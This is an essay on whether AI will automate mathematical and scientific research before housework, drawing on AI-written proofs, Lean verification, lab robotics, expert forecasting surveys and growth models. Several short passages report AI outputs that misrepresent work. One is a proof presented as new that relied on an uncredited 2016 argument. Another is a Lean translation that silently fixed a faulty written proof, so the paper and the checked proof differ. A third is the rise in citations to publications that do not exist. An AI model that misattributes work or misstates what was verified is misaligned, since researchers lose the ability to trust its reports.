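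The other results depend on written arguments, many of which no outsider has confirmed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. One claim still unconfirmed at the time was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*.

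OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

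One of the most prominent claims has since gained support from a rival company. The claim, which came from OpenAI's model, is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The much stronger Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

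Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to develop a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof the next day. OpenAI's weaker claim is therefore true, whether or not its own proof is sound.

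Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in them. The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long, and he has not published a version for people to read.

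Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in theoretical computer science. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though outside mathematicians had not published a full review.

### What a machine-checked proof confirms

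Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but the paper published alongside the Lean code may contain a different argument, so the paper could still contain errors.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used school algebra to show that an AI model can correct an error in a proof while translating it into Lean. They took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, so Lean's acceptance did not show that the original proof was valid.

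They found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of a much more important proof. In September OpenAI announced that its model had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves something weaker by a different route. The run took 88 hours, plus 17 to write the proof in Lean. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the run would have cost a customer about $22 million.

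Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn from the solution will read the paper, whose argument Lean has not checked.

A correct theorem may also fail to answer the question people care about. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Peter Woit of Columbia University denies that this solves half of another famous prize problem, as it appears to. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he argues that the 1,147-page manuscript contains few of the new ideas a real solution would need, and that the physicists who assessed this part mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written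 claims. A proof checker cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what the theorem means.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

People chose the best-known of these problems long before any model attempted them, but models may be starting to pose problems of their own. Some of the questions in the October manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what specialists believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

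People are still finding significance in AI results that nobody had pointed out. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing *New Scientist*, describes a case from December. An OpenAI model had done the difficult work of producing a proof about the complexity of logic circuits, but Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and other outside researchers noticed that it also solved a harder problem than the one set.

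AI companies have also had trouble judging their models' answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *First Proof submissions*. It had thought its solution to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside experts examined it.

The mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends in mathematics. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him saying that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving is now harmful. If he is right, the number of solved problems overstates how much of mathematics has been automated.

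### Reading, proposing and getting the credit

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The false claim embarrassed OpenAI, but finding those papers was still useful.

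Models are less reliable at crediting earlier work. After OpenAI published a result in August about packing balls in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions, a mathematician complained to Scientific American that the proof depended on an argument from his 2016 paper and presented it as new.

It is hard to measure how well models propose ideas when they may have already seen part of the answer. In 2025 a Google system called AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and hadn't yet published it. But the system had received an earlier paper by the group that contained an important part of the explanation.

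A similar question led to a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, the *New York Times* reported.

Both accounts could be largely true. Claude may have made connections that the group had missed, using facts that only the group had. The two sides would then have done different parts of the research, and the word "discovered" doesn't show this division. But if the group had already told Claude what was interesting about the system, people had done the choosing and much of the proposing, and Claude's contribution was smaller. Determining which happened would require a record of what Claude received before each step and what it produced.

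### Research without an answer key

Most research questions cannot be stated as theorems to prove in Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could handle such questions. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

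The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original authors graded the two resulting papers and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two questions are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the design is better than submitting AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, where reviewers are overworked and their verdicts depend partly on luck.

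AI companies' own figures sound more impressive. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people supervised the work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company used the term for a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security.

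Nobody outside the companies has confirmed either measure, but neither necessarily conflicts with the results of Kirgis and colleagues. Much of the work at an AI company is engineering, which the agents in that study did well, so a model could lead a quarter of that work without being able to answer an open question.

### At the laboratory bench

Robots have run scientific experiments since at least 2009, when Ross King and his colleagues in Wales described a machine called Adam. It proposed which yeast genes produced certain enzymes, grew yeast strains to test its proposals, and used the results to choose the next experiments. Adam did all this by itself, but only for one kind of question and one kind of experiment.

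In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool put a robot arm on a wheeled base and had it move between the instruments in their laboratory. Over eight days it ran 688 experiments, using the results so far to decide what to mix next. It found a catalyst for making hydrogen that was six times as active as the starting mixture. The chemists had chosen the goal and the possible ingredients.

General models can now choose which experiments to run. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and an automated laboratory had tested about 36,000 of them. The companies said this cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

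Running experiments is easier to automate than interpreting their results. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. Two specialists in such materials, Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that its software had often analysed the X-ray patterns incorrectly and classified known compounds as new.

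These laboratories suit robots because people arranged them to, with standard containers in known positions, much like the commercial laundries where robots fold napkins. A biologist's ordinary bench is less orderly. An experienced technician working there notices when cells die for no obvious reason or a liquid looks slightly too cloudy.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a language model could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory training to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted a series of standard biology tasks in a real laboratory.

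About four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with about five without them (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might help novices more. But models at that time already beat experts on written questions about laboratory procedures, and access to them did not make novices noticeably more successful in the laboratory.

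### Writing for readers

The October manuscripts suggest that writing papers is not the easiest part of research to automate, even though fluent prose was among the first things language models could produce. In ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

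The start-up Axiom has a specialised system that writes proofs in Lean, and mathematicians then explain the arguments for readers. Peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of the results, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

AI writing tools may also have made published papers less reliable. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. About one in 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026 cited a publication that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose most sharply in mid-2024, as these tools were spreading.

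### Which parts resemble chess

Proving a stated theorem is the part of research most like chess, because proofs can be checked reliably. Predicting a protein's shape is nearly as similar to chess. Checking a new prediction still takes an experiment, but the archive of known protein structures held enough examples for AI systems to learn from.

Reading, proposing and writing are more like drafting a legal argument, because experts need time to evaluate the results and often disagree. Choosing a question is even harder to learn from feedback, because it may take decades to find out whether the question was good.

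Mathematicians can do nearly all their work on a computer, but biologists may have to grow cells to test a hypothesis. This bench work resembles work in a kitchen, though it can be worth rebuilding a laboratory around a robot if it runs the same kind of experiment thousands of times, which few families would do with their kitchens. Exploratory work gains less from robots because the next experiment may need equipment or materials that nobody planned for.

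## Whether research will be automated before housework

We can already check some expert forecasts on this question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could fold laundry by about the start of 2022 (within 5.6 years). They gave the same chance that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050 (within 33.8 years).

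The Putnam milestone came about 24 years early. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year and DeepSeek reported the marks itself, so this wasn't a clean test. But models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it is hard to doubt that they can match the best students.

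The laundry milestone is nearly five years late. The survey defines it as folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". DYNA's commercial robots are reliable enough but too slow. They folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about 100 seconds each, and a shop assistant can fold a shirt in a fraction of that time. Figure's robot had up to three minutes per towel and still failed in 38% of its runs.

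Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, which a later version of the survey defined as when one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Several well-funded companies have been trying to achieve the laundry milestone for years, which weakens the defence that some laboratory could do it if it tried.

Someone relying on Moravec's paradox would have put these two milestones in the right order, which the experts did not. This is only weak support for the paradox, since just three of the survey's 32 milestones required a robot's body. The experts did well at forecasting some of the others. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker within 3.6 years, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

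### Later surveys and the effect of wording

Researchers kept expecting AI to fold laundry before it could succeed in the Putnam mathematics competition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median respondent gave a 55% chance of laundry folding within ten years and a 5% chance of success in the Putnam. These figures come from only 16 and 27 people.

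*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents still expected laundry folding to be automated within ten years and most research tasks to be automated later. The table gives the dates by which respondents in the two surveys thought AI had a 50% chance of success.

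| Milestone | Survey | Expected by about | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not at that speed |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 2050 | Reached by 2025 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not reached |
| Do a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | 2023 | 2042 | Failed in one small test |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Partly reached |
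| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Arguably reached |

The last entry depends on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the definition rules out human help and so excludes the work on the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician did with Claude. If the Navier–Stokes result counts, it came about 24 years early, like the Putnam score. But machine-learning studies are also research, and Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could do the engineering for such a study but did not answer its main question.

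The researchers also expected their own kind of work to be automated late. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences. The researchers may have underestimated the difficulty of jobs that few of them have done, such as wiring a house.

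The survey's fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that they could do so for every occupation by 2098. In 2023 the two dates were 2047 and 2116.

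This gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why it exists, but they suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". If so, the respondents expect physical work to take a long time to automate, which is hard to reconcile with their optimism about automating laundry.

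Other changes of wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, half of the participants gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it by a certain year. For machines that can do every task, the forecast was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. Each participant answered the same version throughout, so the wording affects the dates more than the order of the tasks.

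Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in mainly non-physical occupations, assuming it arrives this century. That is later than the 2042 date for every task, even though the panel's question left out most physical work. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and its organisers think researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

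### The argument for research first

The case that AI will take over research before housework runs roughly as follows:

1. It really is easier to automate expert work at a desk than everyday physical work.
2. The causes of this difference will last for years.
3. Research consists mostly of reasoning at a desk.
4. The remaining parts of research will not hold it back much.
5. Automated research will then speed up robotics, so capable household robots will follow.

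Erdil expects AI to take over "the abstract reasoning parts of math and scientific research", including AI research, relatively early. He expects the same for software engineering, novels, music, digital art and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He thinks companies will keep human managers for social and legal reasons, but that AI will make them much more productive. He expects AI to take over plumbing, surgery and car repair later.

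In a 2021 series of essays, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a hypothetical technology called PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It would do everything people now do to advance science, including improving AI itself, so progress could become extremely fast. PASTA would not need to match people at every other task. But it would have to do or replace the laboratory work that Erdil leaves off his list, so the two men are forecasting different things.

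The trials of robots and language models support the first premise for expert work such as contest mathematics, but not for all expert work. The remaining premises are less certain.

### Whether the causes will last

If robots are clumsy mainly because they have too little data, new recordings such as Figure's could help them catch up quickly, just as image recognition improved suddenly. The gap could last longer if the brain has a much better way of learning movement, as Erdil believes, but a better learning algorithm for robots would remove that obstacle.

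The same causes also slow the automation of some parts of research. Erdil admits that there is little high-quality data to learn research from, and suggests paying people to produce more and generating some with AI. Published papers show finished arguments but usually leave out the abandoned experiments and the reasons for choosing the question. A model that learns from them lacks information about how the research was done, a little like a robot that learns from video without touch.

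Mathematics largely avoids this problem because the proof checker Lean can verify a model's attempts. Most sciences have no comparable way to check answers. AI as Normal Technology argues that AI can't quickly surpass people at medical reasoning if the limit is how much medical knowledge exists. For example, a model can't work out by reasoning alone how patients will respond to a drug that nobody has tested on them.

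So even if the second premise is true, it favours only the kinds of research where feedback is easy to get. In mathematics, such research is already more automated than laundry folding.

### Seventy per cent of a project

Suppose a biology project takes 12 months, with 70% of the time spent on reading, analysis and writing, and 30% on growing cells. If AI cut the first part to nothing, the project would take 3.6 months, making it about 3.3 times as fast. A more capable AI couldn't speed it up further unless it also shortened the work with the cells.

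More generally, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of

*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who described a similar limit on computers with many processors in 1967. With *f* at 0.7, making the desk work ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 2.7, and making it infinitely fast only raises that to 3.3. For a mathematician with *f* at 0.95, the limit is a factor of 20.

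The percentages here are invented, and nobody has good figures for research as a whole. Physical work is probably a small share of theoretical physics and a very large share of field ecology, so the third premise, that research is mostly desk work, holds for only some subjects.

A defender of the fourth premise could reply that better thinking can reduce the amount of physical work. If AI chose experiments so well that the biologists needed only half as many, the project would take 1.8 months and run 6.7 times as fast. AlphaFold can replace many laboratory measurements altogether.

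Automating the desk work also increases the benefit of speeding up the rest. In the original project, halving the time spent on cells would have raised the project's speed by only 18%. Once the desk work takes no time, the same improvement doubles the speed. Laboratories would therefore have much stronger reasons to buy robots.

Some delays are harder to reduce. If doctors want to know whether patients survive for five years after a treatment, they have to wait five years. Mathematicians don't have this problem, but they may need months to understand proofs that a model wrote in hours. That delay is a bottleneck only if the aim is to understand the proofs rather than just to have them.

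### A growth model with expensive physical work

Amdahl's law assumes that extra thinking can't replace any physical work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, makes a milder assumption about a whole economy. He builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers can do any job that growth depends on, given enough computing power, and workers' share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara adds the assumption that physical tasks need far more computing power than mental ones, and that computers may never do some of them. Output is then

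*Y* = *A* · *C*^(1−β) · *P*^β

where *C* is the amount of mental work, *P* is the amount of physical work, *A* is general productivity, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much physical work matters.

If β is 0.3 and AI increases mental work a hundredfold, output rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. Amdahl's law would give 3.3 for the corresponding case, a hundredfold speed-up of 70% of the work. In Bara's formula, physical tasks slow growth but don't cap it. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about which formula is closer to the truth. The answer probably differs between subjects, since good theory can replace many of a chemist's experiments but few of a surveyor's visits.

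If people still have to do some essential physical work, their share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero. Bara concludes that skilled physical workers would keep their economic value, and that governments should consider investing in tools that make these workers more productive.

His numerical example is much less convincing than the formula. He assumes that an hour of human mental work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations and an hour of physical work 10²¹, and that the world's computing power grows by about 22% a year. Under these assumptions, AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

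Those dates depend on what looks like a mistake in the units. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses the same number as a yearly total, although a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With only that corrected, computers in the example could do all the mental work from the start and all the physical work after about six years. The example also has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic number would make the dates later again.

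Bara's estimate of the computation needed for physical work also seems too high. Erdil estimates that an entire human brain performs at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in an hour, about a 28th of Bara's figure. In any case, if robots mainly lack data, a date calculated from the growth of computing power is a poor guide to when they will do housework.

### From automated research to better robots

AI has already done parts of robotics research. In 2023 a team that included researchers at Nvidia had GPT-4 write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. GPT-4 revised each formula based on the training results, and its formulas outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks. With this method, a simulated robot hand learned to spin a pen.

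But robotics has its own version of the cell-growing problem. Even if AI researchers designed a thousand ways to train a robot to make beds, somebody would still have to test them on real beds. Simulation can replace many physical trials when training robots to walk, but fewer when training them to handle cloth. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible if AI researchers first make simulations much more accurate.

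Experts' opinions are less relevant to this premise than they seem. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within 30 years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the median for such an acceleration within two years was only 20%. Since "every task" includes housework, these estimates don't cover the disputed case, where machines can do research but not housework.

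The fifth premise isn't needed for research to come first, but it affects how much the order matters. If automated research makes capable household robots possible within three years, people will have little time to notice that research came first. If that takes thirty years, a generation may choose careers with the gap in mind.

### Broad automation and the case against forecasting

In March 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett published an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter called "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D". They argued that research and development accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and that investment in equipment and other improvements account for much of the rest. They added that a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. On this view, AI will spread through ordinary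 work before it fully automates research.

The second argument is a direct objection to the forecast that research will be automated first. It is compatible with Erdil's list, which covers only the abstract parts of research, and the record so far supports it fairly well. Models prove theorems, but people still choose most of the questions and do much of the laboratory work. It is less clear whether the argument also gives reason to doubt that housework will be automated last, since an AI that can't pick up a sock could still do most office jobs.

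The argument about growth is more open to dispute. Companies that pay for research don't receive all its benefits, because others copy and build on the results. The economists Charles Jones and John Williams estimated in 1998 that the United States would benefit from spending at least two to four times as much on research as it did. AI could also speed up research a good deal without doing anyone's whole job. Erdil and Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so they now also have a commercial interest in their view.

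Narayanan thinks people should rely much less on such forecasts. In AI as Normal Technology, he argues that predictions based on Moravec's paradox cause needless alarm about superhuman reasoning and false comfort about robots. New abilities also take a long time to spread, so governments can wait until a technology clearly works before preparing for its effects. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Policymakers are only now reacting to driverless cars, despite Waymo's many years of public testing.

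His history is a good argument for preparing earlier, but people still need forecasts. He writes that there was little reason to doubt that driverless cars would one day be viable, which was itself a forecast. A school-leaver choosing between plumbing and biology has to decide before the technology arrives.

AI may also spread faster than electric motors did. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under three years and a 50% chance that it takes under ten. He compares this with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. These are one person's guesses, but if they are about right, governments would have much less time than in Narayanan's example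 of electricity.

### Being able to do a task and doing it widely

The survey dates for every task and occupation concern what machines could do, not how many people use them. A robot might fold shirts perfectly in a laboratory but cost too much for anyone to buy, while a less capable machine might sell by the million because somebody has adapted the surroundings to it.

Factories show how useful such adaptation can be. Market Business News reports that five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and that companies installed more than 600,000 that year. Most of these robots don't need to cope with unfamiliar objects. Even a humanoid robot benefits from a controlled setting. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and partitions,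 and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

Measured by hours saved, machines took over a good deal of housework long before they proved new theorems. A washing machine, for example, only has to handle clothes inside a closed drum, while people do the loading, hanging and folding. The housework that remains is largely work that engineers couldn't enclose in this way, so it is harder to automate than housework as a whole.

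A general household robot has to be worth its price for this remaining work. At $499 a month, 1X's NEO costs as much as about 17 hours of cleaning at $30 an hour, or about four hours a week. It would have to do at least that much useful work each week, after subtracting the time its owner spends supervising it and correcting its mistakes. A current factory humanoid costs $35,000, according to a Fortune (2026) article on Bank of America's forecast of three billion humanoid robots by 2060. The bank acknowledges technical, regulatory and economic obstacles.

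Safety may hold back household robots even after they become competent. A factory can keep people away from a machine, but a family wants the robot in the same room as the children. If it injures somebody, the owner, the manufacturer and perhaps a remote operator may dispute who should pay. New European Union rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, clarify that manufacturers can be liable for defective software as well as hardware. The rules may reassure buyers, though they may also make manufacturers more cautious.

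Research software is usually easier to adopt than a household robot. A mathematician can start using a new model on the day it comes out, and a wrong proof doesn't injure anyone. But a company that uses AI to design a drug still has to make the drug, test it on patients and persuade a regulator that it is safe, so AI may change the desk work years before anyone receives a better treatment.
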